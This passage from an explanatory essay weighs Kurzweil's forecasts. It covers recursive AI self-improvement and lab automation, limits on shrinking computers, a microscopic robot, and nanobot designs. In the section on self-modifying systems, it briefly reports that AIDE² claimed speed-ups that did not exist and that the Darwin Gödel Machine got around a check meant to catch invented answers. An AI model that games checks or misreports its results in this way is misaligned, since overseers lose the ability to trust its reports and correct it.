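Suppose a 1 percent gain in the efficiency of algorithms makes AI 2 percent more capable, and each 1 percent gain in capability speeds up the discovery of new algorithms by 0.3 percent. The loop then has a strength of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Existing algorithms also affect new discoveries directly, as in Jones's model. If this effect has a strength of 0.3, the total is 0.9. A 1 percent gain in efficiency then raises the speed of improvement by only 0.9 percent, so the percentage growth rate falls. The total has to exceed 1 for the growth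 rate to rise.

To apply this condition to real AI systems, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it as a product of three quantities that must exceed 1:

1. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that both triple every year, which gives a return of 1.
2. The response of research effort to AI capability is almost entirely unknown.
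3. The response of capability to better algorithms is about 6.5. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, and use the exponential of that score.

The second quantity must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15 percent. If a system that scores one point higher increases research effort by 15 percent, that effort eventually makes algorithms 15 percent more efficient, which is roughly the gain needed to add another point.

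Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 percent more productive.

No one has measured that gain directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate an average over a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, well below 15.

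A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. On these figures, each point produces about 0.6 of another point, which produces a further 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 points. Progress could therefore become about two and a half times as fast as without the feedback, but it would keep up that pace only as long as laboratories continued to add staff and hardware.

### How reliable the calibration is

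The 9 percent comes from the staff's own impressions, not from measuring the effect of one extra point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point over 16 points. Staff productivity also overstates the gain in research, because research needs computing power as well as labour. For the gain to average 15 percent per point, the staff would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

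Two other problems make the estimate hard to interpret. The staff were describing their work with Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points refer to Opus 4.8. The estimate also averages over all 16 points, but the most recent points may have helped far more than the first few, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably rising. The loop could be close to the threshold now even if it was well below it on average.

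The threshold is also uncertain. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from about threefold to tenfold a year. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The table shows how the threshold changes if the third quantity stays at 6.5.

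| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 15% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 7% |
| 3 times | 10 times | 32% |

With the highest estimate of algorithmic progress and no change in research effort, 9 percent would be above the threshold. The calibration is more useful for identifying what researchers need to measure than for showing that the loop is too weak.

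Even its best-measured quantity, the 6.5, depends on the doubtful assumption that better algorithms have the same effect as more hardware. Other researchers have found that past improvements helped mostly in very large training runs. If that continues, an AI system with a fixed amount of hardware could invent excellent algorithms and be unable to use them. But engineers may have developed algorithms for large runs because their budgets were growing, and a system with a fixed budget would have reason to look for different ones.

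Acceleration could also stop soon after it began if AI improved only some parts of training, because the other parts would then limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt." They also think AI progress might accelerate on tasks that are easy to check, such as optimizing code, without AI becoming much better at other work in the economy.

The calibration leaves out money. More capable AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more hardware and data to make AI still more capable. This loop is slower than the one through algorithms because companies have to build data centres. But the effects of the two loops add together, so progress could accelerate even if the loop through algorithms were too weak to cause acceleration alone.

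### Whether research can speed up without more computing power

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. If a laboratory had a hundred times as many researchers but no more computers, most of them might end up waiting for experiments to finish. How much this would limit progress depends on how easily researchers can use thought to reduce the computing they need, for instance by choosing better experiments or testing ideas on small models.

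Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily labour can replace computing power. Above 1, labour can largely replace it, and below 1, research needs both. Suppose the two matter equally at the start, and the number of researchers grows a hundredfold while computing power stays the same. With an elasticity of 2, research output would rise about thirtyfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would not quite double, however many more researchers were added.

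Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the laboratories responded by buying much more of it per employee. The size of that response gave an estimate of 2.58, which means that computing power and labour are good substitutes.

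Whitfill and Wu then accounted for the growth of the leading models. If experiments must be nearly as large as the best current model to be informative, they have become more expensive even as computing power has become cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. In that case, an explosion from software alone would require ideas to become easier to find as the field advances, which they consider fairly implausible.

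The data are too weak to settle which version is right. They consist of 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant over time, although the second version is about that number. In one of their checks, a different way of calculating hardware prices lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is also below 1.

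Eth and Davidson (2025) are more optimistic about a loop that runs without additional chips. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that past research improved algorithms quickly enough for the feedback to overcome diminishing returns. It considers two bottlenecks, the months it takes to train a system from scratch and the computing power that experiments need, and describes possible ways to ease both. For example, with better algorithms, training runs and experiments need less computing power, so a laboratory can do more of them with the hardware it has.

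This answer works if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, but less well if the experiments have to grow along with the best models. A new algorithm that halves the computing needed for an experiment also halves the computing needed to train the leading model. If the laboratory uses the freed computing to train a larger model, the number of experiments it can run near that model's size stays the same. An AI system that could reliably predict the results of large experiments from small ones would remove much of the bottleneck, so the outcome still depends partly on how good AI becomes at research.

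### What AI does inside the laboratories

AI already does a large part of the practical work. Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May 2026. But code is only one input to research, and who wrote it is weak evidence of who decided what to build. *递归自我改进* (2026), a survey on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, reports that AI writes over 75 percent of Google's production code, but that only 11.9 percent of proposed code changes involve very little human interaction.

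In *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, the Chinese technology blog 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) describes OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. OpenAI both set this goal and judged that it had met it. An intern of this kind would do much of the work of research, but people would still choose the questions. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

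In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, written for the policy institute RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no publicly disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. The leading laboratories also do not systematically report how much of their progress comes from AI-generated ideas.

An independent test suggests why choosing the questions and judging the answers might remain a bottleneck. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that researchers from several universities and the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and access to powerful computers. The researchers who wrote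 the original papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had read the literature, set up the computers and run hundreds of experiments without help. But they chose weak experiments, drew conclusions that the results did not support and kept following ideas that had failed. One agent reviewed its own draft ten times and never found it good enough to accept, but still did not fix the main problems. Neither agent used half its budget.

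Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had their own views on how to answer the questions. Cunningham and colleagues also report a more favourable result from Anthropic, which compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models from 2025. Both results could be accurate, because choosing well at one point in a project is easier than directing a whole project for six days.

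### What researchers in the field expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and other organisations for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Fifteen of them also distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected AI to find coming up with good ideas harder. Two thought that even producing ideas would be easy, and that the hard part would be telling good ones from bad.

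Eleven people mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Only two clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement, but 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth because of technical constraints. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

The two groups explained this divide differently. People at the companies said they had watched one objection after another turn out to be wrong. Sceptics pointed out that companies have investors to impress, and that people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join them. One doctoral student said that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion at a university risked ridicule.

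Field and colleagues published these results in March 2026, but they held the interviews in August and September 2025, before the laboratories reported most of the automation described above. Only 25 of the 182 people they invited agreed to take part. The interviews are therefore better evidence of why people hold their views than of how many researchers share them.

### AI systems that change themselves

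Some experiments test the loop by letting an AI system modify itself. In July 2026, the start-up Weco described a system called AIDE², in which one agent spent eight days rewriting the code of another. The first agent found seven improvements, and the result beat a version that human engineers had refined for two years. Weco claims only that the system has reached the first of three levels of self-improvement. The first agent changed the program around the language model but not the model itself, which limits what such rewriting can achieve.

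虎嗅网's survey also describes a method that lets a model edit its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A model with 27 billion weights improved in eight consecutive rounds and gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen. The method had no effect on smaller models or damaged them. Eight successful rounds are more than most earlier experiments achieved, but progress would be accelerating only if later rounds brought larger gains than earlier ones or took less time.

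These systems also have to find out which changes are real improvements. AIDE² sometimes reported speed-ups that did not exist, and an earlier self-modifying system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, found ways around a check meant to catch invented answers. Researchers can prevent some of this by hiding the tests from the system, but testing is expensive. In one study that 虎嗅网 cites, testing accounted for 75 to 94 percent of the total cost. If this cost does not fall as the systems improve, it will limit the loop as slow experiments do.

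Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, compared the published methods and similarly concluded that AI systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing them, but that no study has yet shown reliable acceleration.

Spending more on today's agents does not solve the problem either. Cunningham and colleagues report a METR experiment in which an agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agent found improvements cheaply at first, but its progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars. Human programmers kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1 percent. The agent seems to have run out of easy discoveries, although its results come from a single run.

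### Whether progress has accelerated

The most direct recent evidence on acceleration is a November 2026 METR report commissioned by Anthropic. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's test scores had risen as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. On those figures, Anthropic would have made 1.2 years' worth of progress that year without AI's help.

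Outsiders can't check this estimate properly because Anthropic removed the evidence METR had found most useful, arguing that other companies might copy its techniques. Salvaggio also notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had a financial interest in the result.

Even if the estimate is accurate, a doubling of the pace does not show that the loop sustains itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a loop below the threshold could still multiply the pace of progress by as much as 2.5. Anthropic was also adding staff and hardware during that year, and the acceleration might have stopped if both had stayed constant.

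Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, explains why speed is a poor guide by using an idea from the study of epidemics. The reproduction number of a disease is the number of people that each patient infects, and the disease spreads if it is above 1. Burtsev defines a similar number for AI research:

reproduction number = gain in research productivity × share of the gain that reaches the next system ÷ rate at which research gets harder

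When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and when it is below 1, the effect fades. More staff and hardware speed everything up but, in Burtsev's basic model, do not change the number. A company can therefore make rapid progress with a number below 1. The number can also pass 1 without anyone noticing, because the extra growth is small at first.

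The length of the development cycle, like Ord's generation time, limits how fast improvements can build on one another. If the number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most 50% every six months, no matter how many researchers the company employs.

Burtsev also shows that companies can pass the threshold together when none of them does so alone. Suppose each improvement at one of two laboratories leads on average to 0.6 more there and, because people change jobs and ideas spread, 0.5 more at its rival. Each improvement then leads to 1.1 more in total, so improvements build up across the two laboratories. An estimate from a single company, such as the 9 percent for Anthropic, would leave out the part of the loop that runs through its competitors.

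Full automation of AI research would not settle the question either. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will be able to build its own successor without people. Even then, each successor could take longer to build than the last if the problems became harder quickly enough. AI could also make each round faster than the one before while people remained involved in every project.

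Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomized experiment to measure how much a more capable model adds to researchers' productivity. A laboratory could give some teams a new model, leave the others with the old one, and compare what they achieve with the same computing power. If a model one point better on the index raised research productivity by 15 percent or more, the loop would reach their threshold.

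## Whether computers can keep shrinking while gaining power

Kurzweil's merger could happen without a self-sustaining improvement loop, but it needs computers that fit inside the brain's finest blood vessels and can still do something useful there. For about forty years, computers gained power almost automatically as they shrank, because making transistors (the electronic switches in chips) smaller also made them cheaper, faster and more energy-efficient. Since the mid-2000s, engineers have increasingly had to choose between these advantages.

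### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on the most economical chip was doubling every year. He expected this to continue for ten years, and in 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. Moore's law in this form describes the number of components on a chip, not its speed or energy use. Manufacturers can keep up with it by making larger chips as well as smaller components.

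The gains in speed and energy came from a second regularity, which Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM described in 1974. The power that a transistor uses is roughly

power = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it has to move for each volt), V is the voltage, and f is the number of times it switches per second. Suppose engineers halve every length on a chip and also halve the voltage. The capacitance halves, so each switching takes an eighth of the energy. The transistor can also switch twice as fast, so its power falls to a quarter. Four of the new transistors fit where one used to be, and together they use as much power as the old one did. Engineers call this Dennard scaling. It gave them four times as many transistors running twice as fast, with no extra heat.

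All of this depends on lowering the voltage. The table shows what happens when engineers halve every length but leave the voltage alone.

| After halving every length | Voltage halves too | Voltage stays the same, speed doubles | Voltage and speed stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switching | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Power per transistor | 1/4 | the same | 1/2 |
| Transistors in the same area | 4 times | 4 times | 4 times |
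| Heat from the same area | the same | 4 times | 2 times |

### Why Dennard scaling failed

A transistor is off when the voltage on its gate, the part that controls it, is below a threshold, but some current still leaks through. At room temperature, even an ideal conventional transistor leaks ten times as much current for every 60 millivolts that engineers lower the threshold. Lowering it by 0.3 volts would make the leak 100,000 times as large.

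The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) describes two limits that engineers ran into. It was hard to get the voltage below about one volt, and current leaked through the insulating layer under the gate once that layer was less than seven atoms thick. In 2007 manufacturers redesigned the gate with a different insulator, hafnium oxide, which helped with the leakage but not the voltage.

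Heat then became the limit on speed. According to Horowitz (2014), a cheap heatsink and a reasonably quiet fan can remove at most about 100 watts from an office computer. Processors reached that level in the early 2000s, just as the voltage began falling more slowly. Designers responded by lowering the switching speed and putting several processors on each chip. Moore's law continued because they could still fit more transistors on a chip, but they could no longer run all of them faster without more cooling.

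The end of Dennard scaling matters more for merging computers with the body than for AI, because a data centre can deal with the extra heat by using more electricity and bigger cooling systems, and a computer inside the body can't.

### Transistors in 2026

Manufacturers name each generation of chips after a length, such as "2 nanometres", but no part of the chip is that size. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* calls the names marketing and recommends using two real measurements instead. The gate pitch is the distance from one transistor's gate to the next. The cell height is the height of the standard blocks from which designers assemble a circuit. Multiplying the two gives the smallest area a block can take up.

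imec, a semiconductor research institute in Belgium, published a roadmap for both measurements in 2026. The table takes the dates and lengths from Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, and the last column multiplies them.

| Generation | Expected | Gate pitch | Cell height | Area compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | in use now | 48 nm | 132 nm | 100% |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 82% |
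| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 65% |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 53% |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 42% |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 31% |

By 2038, about 3.2 times as many blocks would fit into the same area, which is a doubling every seven years. A doubling every two years would have given 64 times as many. The gate pitch hardly changes after 2030, so most of the gain comes from reducing the cell height. Imec expects manufacturers to start stacking the two kinds of transistor in a circuit on top of each other in about 2033. Tom's Hardware notes that stacking makes cooling harder, because more transistors produce heat in the same area.

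The plans of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, match the first step of this roadmap. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026), the company expects its A14 generation to fit 23 percent more logic into the same area than N2 and to use 25 to 30 percent less power at the same speed. A13 is due a year later, and TSMC (2026) claims it will save 6 percent in area.

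On-chip memory has shrunk even less reliably. In TSMC's N3E generation, the cell that stores one bit was no smaller than in the previous generation, at 0.021 square micrometres. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* reports that it shrank again with N2. A single layer of N3E memory cells as wide as a red blood cell would hold about 2,400 bits, enough for 300 letters of text, and leave no room for a processor.

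*Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (Wong, Koch and Chiang, 2026) reports that improvements in size, power and cost have "slowed to a crawl" even though demand for chips has never been higher. Kurzweil's forecast of a slowdown by about 2020 was roughly right. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that the key features on a chip would by then be about four nanometres across, the width of 20 carbon atoms, and could shrink no further. But he also said that Intel's chief technology officer expected three-dimensional molecular circuits to take over before 2020. In 2026, manufacturers are still planning to stack ordinary silicon transistors, and they don't expect to do so until the 2030s.

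### From a pea to a blood cell

Kurzweil gave the same interviewer the calculation behind his forecast of blood-cell-sized computers. He started with a brain implant for Parkinson's disease, which he described as pea-sized. He said technology was shrinking by a factor of 100 per decade, which would make such devices "100,000 times smaller in 25 years", or the size of a blood cell.

The first step is correct, since a factor of 100 per decade comes to 100,000 after 25 years. The second is wrong if the factor refers to volume, as he had indicated earlier in the interview. A red blood cell has a volume of roughly 90 cubic micrometres, and a pea eight millimetres across has about three billion times that volume. The table shows the same calculation for the phone he uses in his talks.

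| Starting point in 2009 | Shrinkage needed to reach a red blood cell | Size after shrinking 100,000-fold | Date of reaching a red blood cell at 100-fold per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pea-sized implant | 3 billion-fold | 30,000 red blood cells | about 2056 |
| Phone of 100 cubic centimetres | 1.1 trillion-fold | 11 million red blood cells (one cubic millimetre) | about 2069 |

Choosing a white blood cell with ten times the volume of a red one would bring each date forward by only five years.

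Kurzweil may have mixed up volume and length. A pea is about a thousand times as wide as a red blood cell, so a device that became 100,000 times narrower would easily be small enough. But nothing in computing has shrunk that fast in length. The smallest features on Intel's processors shrank from 10 micrometres in 1971 to about 45 nanometres in 2009. That is roughly a factor of four per decade in length, or about 70 in volume, which is close to Kurzweil's 100. His rate was therefore reasonable when he gave it, but the conclusion he drew from it was wrong.

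Kurzweil repeated the claim in a more recent talk, saying that the computation in a smartphone "will soon fit in a blood cell". The website LifeArchitect transcribes the talk in *Ray Kurzweil*.

Phones are about as large as they were in 2009, although at his rate they should be more than two thousand times smaller. Manufacturers have used denser chips to make phones more powerful rather than smaller, because people need a screen they can read and a battery that lasts all day. The size of a phone therefore does not show how small a computer can be, but it shows that engineers often have to choose between a smaller machine and a more powerful one.

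### The energy a blood-cell computer would need

A computer that fit inside a red blood cell and performed 10^15 operations per second would roughly match one large AI chip of the mid-2020s and reach a tenth of Kurzweil's estimate for the brain. Such chips use about a picojoule, a trillionth of a joule, for each operation. At that efficiency, the cell-sized computer would need a kilowatt, as much as a small electric heater.

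Better technology could reduce this figure a great deal, but ordinary computers have a minimum, which the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer identified in 1961. Before a computer erases a bit, the bit may be 0 or 1. Afterwards it is always 0. The memory has gone from two possible states to one, so it has become more orderly, and the second law of thermodynamics requires its surroundings to become less orderly by at least as much. The computer does this by giving off heat. The least possible amount for each bit, the Landauer limit, is

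E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, E is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If every operation erased exactly one bit, 10^15 operations per second would take 3 microwatts.

The brain uses about 20 watts and has a volume of 1.3 litres. The table compares its power consumption per unit of volume with that of a computer the size of a red blood cell doing 10^15 operations per second.

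| Energy per operation | Total power | Power per unit of volume, compared with the brain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 picojoule, about the level of today's AI chips | 1 kilowatt | 700 trillion times |
| 2 femtojoules, the brain's own figure if it does 10^16 operations per second | 2 watts | 1.4 trillion times |
| Landauer limit, one bit per operation | 3 microwatts | 2 million times |

If a computer the size of a red blood cell used no more power per unit of volume than brain tissue, it would run on at most about 1.4 trillionths of a watt. That would allow roughly one operation per second at a picojoule per operation, or more than 400 million per second at the Landauer limit.

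Heat is less of a problem for a single device than the last row of the table suggests, because very small objects lose heat quickly and 3 microwatts is a tiny amount. But Kurzweil expects millions or even billions of nanobots in the brain, and seven million of these computers would give off as much heat as the brain itself. The row's figure is also too low, because real operations erase many bits and an ordinary chip loses all the energy that holds a bit in place. That energy has to be dozens of times the Landauer limit, or random heat would flip the bit.

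Present technology is a factor of 300 million away from the limit in the table. If each generation of transistors used 30 percent less energy and a new one came every three years, closing the gap would take about 165 years. This is not a forecast, because designers also save energy in other ways, such as calculating with less precise numbers. But the pace of TSMC's next generation is much too slow to put a powerful computer in a blood cell by the 2030s.

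### Reversible and three-dimensional circuits

The Landauer limit applies only when a computer erases information, and in principle it never has to. Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation without erasing anything. It keeps all its intermediate results, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards until the rest of its memory is as it was at the start. Because no information is lost, physics sets no minimum for the heat the computer gives off.

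Such a reversible computer still loses some energy to electrical resistance, but it loses less when it runs more slowly. At half the speed, each operation wastes about half as much energy, but the computer needs twice as many switches to do the same amount of work per second. It also needs memory for the intermediate results. Reversible computing on its own therefore saves energy by using more space. Engineers can add racks to a data centre, but space is what a computer the size of a blood cell lacks most.

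Three-dimensional circuits could provide that room. The transistors on today's chips sit in a thin layer on a much thicker piece of silicon. If engineers could use the whole volume of a red blood cell, it would hold about 90 million switches 10 nanometres across. To reach a total of 10^15 switches per second, each would have to switch only 11 million times per second, a few hundred times slower than in a modern processor. Reversible circuits work best at such low speeds, so combining them with three-dimensional circuits is a good argument against the claim that physics forbids a useful computer of this size.

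They are a weaker answer to the demand for 10^15 operations. Multiplying two ordinary numbers takes on the order of a thousand switchings, so for 10^15 multiplications per second each switch would have to work 11 billion times per second, which would remove the advantage of running slowly. At the slower speed, the computer could do about 10^12 multiplications per second. That is still far more than a phone could do in 2009, so Kurzweil's claim about the phone may be physically possible even though his dates don't follow from his data.

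Biology also shows that very small things can store a lot of information. A gut bacterium has a volume of about one cubic micrometre, a small fraction of a red blood cell's, and its DNA holds about nine million bits. But the bacterium reads its DNA slowly, and engineers can't build with comparable precision in three dimensions. They have made reversible logic only in small test circuits, and nobody knows how to fill a solid volume with working switches and wire them together.

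### The smallest robot with a computer

In December 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Michigan announced the smallest robot yet that carries its own programmable computer. Penn Engineering's *Penn and Michigan Create World’s Smallest Programmable, Autonomous Robots* (2025) gives its size as about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres. It looks like a speck of dust and costs about a cent each to make in large numbers. It swims by creating an electric field that pushes ions in the surrounding water, and the ions drag the water along.

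The robot can measure the temperature and change course in response. Lassiter, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Microscopic Robots That Sense, Think, Act, and Compute*, programmed it to look for warmth. If its latest reading was lower than the previous one, it swam in an arc to explore; if higher, it turned on the spot. When they cooled the area around it, it swam off until it found somewhere warmer. It can also report a temperature by moving in a pattern that the researchers read through a microscope.

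The robot's computer has room for 32 instructions of 11 bits each, 16 bytes of data and four more bytes for the numbers it is working on, about 500 bits in all. The computer that Kurzweil shared with the rest of MIT as a student was an IBM 7094, which normally had about 1.2 million bits of memory. The robot is vastly smaller than the 7094 but has less than a two-thousandth of its memory.

To work within these limits, the designers created special instructions, such as "measure the temperature" or "move for this many cycles", that each replace dozens of ordinary ones. They load programs in two stages with flashes of light, so that external equipment serves as extra memory.

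Power is the main reason for these limits. Michigan Engineering's *World's smallest programmable robots perform tasks* reports that the computer runs on 75 nanowatts, 100,000 times less than a smart watch needs, and that the solar cells that supply this power take up most of the robot. The robot uses less than twice as much power per unit of volume as the brain, so it is a realistic example of what a computer can do with as little energy as living tissue uses.

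Lassiter and colleagues could not use the latest transistors, which leak too much power. They chose an older 55-nanometre manufacturing process and had to store data in large memory cells that leak very little. They describe this as a trade-off "between leakage and intelligence". Leakage, the problem that ended Dennard scaling, therefore affects the smallest computers most. A phone can work even if every transistor wastes a little power, but the robot's processor loses up to 15 nanowatts to leakage, a fifth of what the solar cells provide.

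This makes it hard to shrink the robot further. A version with the surface area of a red blood cell would catch about 1/1,200 as much light, which would supply about 60 trillionths of a watt. The present processor alone leaks more than 200 times that much power. Lassiter and colleagues estimate that a more advanced process could increase the memory nearly a hundredfold at the robot's present size, but only if the threshold voltage stays high enough to control leakage.

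Accounts of the robot's swimming speed differ. Lassiter and colleagues measured 3 to 5 micrometres per second, so the robot would take about a minute to travel its own length. Penn Engineering gives a top speed of one body length per second. That figure is plausible for an improved version, because Lassiter and colleagues had reached nearly a millimetre per second in earlier experiments with a higher voltage.

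The robot has the volume of about 33,000 red blood cells. This happens to be almost exactly the size that Kurzweil's pea-sized implant would reach after shrinking 100,000-fold, and the robot arrived nine years before his date of 2034. The rate of shrinkage also supports him. Engineers first built roughly millimetre-sized robots with comparable equipment more than twenty years ago, and this one has a ten-thousandth of their volume, a reduction of nearly 100-fold per decade. But almost all of that reduction came in one step after two decades with little change, and the designers gave up most of the computing power to achieve it.

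### The most powerful computers are getting bigger

The most capable AI systems run on very large machines. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing equipment at Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, had a power capacity of about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. Colossus 2, which had led the ranking in September, was second with 946. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The data center figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and other evidence, and about one in five is wrong by a factor of more than 1.4, so the order of the top two is uncertain. But the largest sites are clearly getting larger. Microsoft is building one in Wisconsin that should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

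Epoch AI also found that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. On imec's roadmap, the number of circuits that fit into a given area doubles every seven years. Denser chips therefore explain only a small part of this growth in capacity, and most of it comes from buying more chips and supplying them with more electricity.

Even individual processors are becoming larger. A chipmaking machine can print an area of only about 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, so manufacturers join several pieces of this size in one package. TSMC now produces packages with 5.5 times this area, plans to reach 14 times in 2028 and expects to offer a whole-wafer version with 40 times the area in 2029. The whole-wafer version would cover about half a sheet of letter paper, or somewhat more.

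"Smaller" and "more powerful" therefore describe the same machine less and less. Kurzweil's comparison of the MIT mainframe with a phone is about the size of a computer of a given power, which has fallen enormously since the 1960s and will probably keep falling. The most powerful computer of the day, however, has grown from filling a large room in the 1960s to covering a whole site now, because anyone who can fit more computing into a small space can also fill a large space with it.

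Kurzweil can accept this, because his nanobots would leave most of the computing to the cloud. Passing on signals takes far fewer operations, which avoids most of the energy problem, but the robots would still have to shrink. A nanobot that reaches neurons through the capillaries has to be about as small as a blood cell, and the Penn and Michigan robot is far too wide. At Kurzweil's rate of 100-fold shrinkage per decade, engineers would need another 23 years, until about 2048, to make it small enough.

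## Whether devices that small can work inside the body and brain

Even a computer small enough to fit into a capillary might not work in the body, because blood is full of proteins that stick to foreign surfaces and immune cells that attack foreign objects, and brain tissue tolerates very little extra heat. Nobody has built a robot of that size that can do useful work in these conditions. The evidence on whether this is possible comes partly from detailed designs for nanobots, which physicists and chemists have disputed for decades, and partly from much simpler devices that researchers have put into the brains of mice and people.

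### An artificial red blood cell

Robert Freitas published the best-known design, an artificial red blood cell called the respirocyte, in 1998. *Respirocytes* (Freitas, 2002) describes it as a hollow sphere of diamond-like material one micrometre across, about an eighth the width of a natural red blood cell. It would consist of 18 billion atoms, each in a planned position.

The sphere would contain tanks for oxygen, carbon dioxide and water. It would take on or release water to adjust its weight. Tiny wheels in its surface, called sorting rotors, would pump the gases. The pockets on each wheel's rim would fit only one kind of molecule. In the lungs, a pocket would catch an oxygen molecule from the blood, the wheel would turn, and a rod would push the molecule into the tank, which could hold gas at up to 1,000 times atmospheric pressure. Elsewhere in the body, the wheels would turn the other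 way and let the oxygen out. The device would pick up carbon dioxide there and release it in the lungs. It would get its energy by combining glucose from the blood with some of its oxygen, and a doctor could send it commands as pulses of pressure.

According to Freitas (2000) in *Species Respirocytes*, a respirocyte could deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red cells because its tanks hold gas tightly packed. About a teaspoon of fluid containing five trillion devices could do the work of all the red cells in a person's body. After a one-litre injection, a person could hold their breath for 3.8 hours.

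Each respirocyte would carry ten copies of a computer that handles 10,000 bits per second, roughly what an IBM machine from 1960 could do. That is probably enough to run its pumps. But all ten copies and their memories would have to fit into a cube 100 nanometres wide. On TSMC's N3E chips, the memory cell for a single bit covers the area of a square 145 nanometres wide. Freitas assumes mechanical computers with moving parts the size of molecules, which nobody knows how to build.

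Freitas analyses the safety of single devices carefully, but is less careful about trillions of them. If all 12 of a respirocyte's power plants jammed at full power, it would give off 7.3 trillionths of a watt, which Freitas notes the surrounding blood would easily absorb. But the litre dose contains 954 trillion devices. If they all failed this way, for instance because of a faulty command, they would give off about 7,000 watts, about 70 times the heat of a resting body. Freitas gives every component at least tenfold backup, but backup parts do not protect against an error that all the devices share.

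In 2001 he thought engineers might be able to build such machines in 10 to 30 years. That period ends in 2031, and nobody has yet made a working sorting rotor.

### How physics changes at small sizes

In *The future of nanotechnology*, published in Physics World in 2004, the British physicist Richard Jones explained that pictures of tiny submarines in the blood look absurd to many scientists because they show scaled-down versions of large machines. Viscosity, Brownian motion and surface forces matter far more at that size than they do for large machines.

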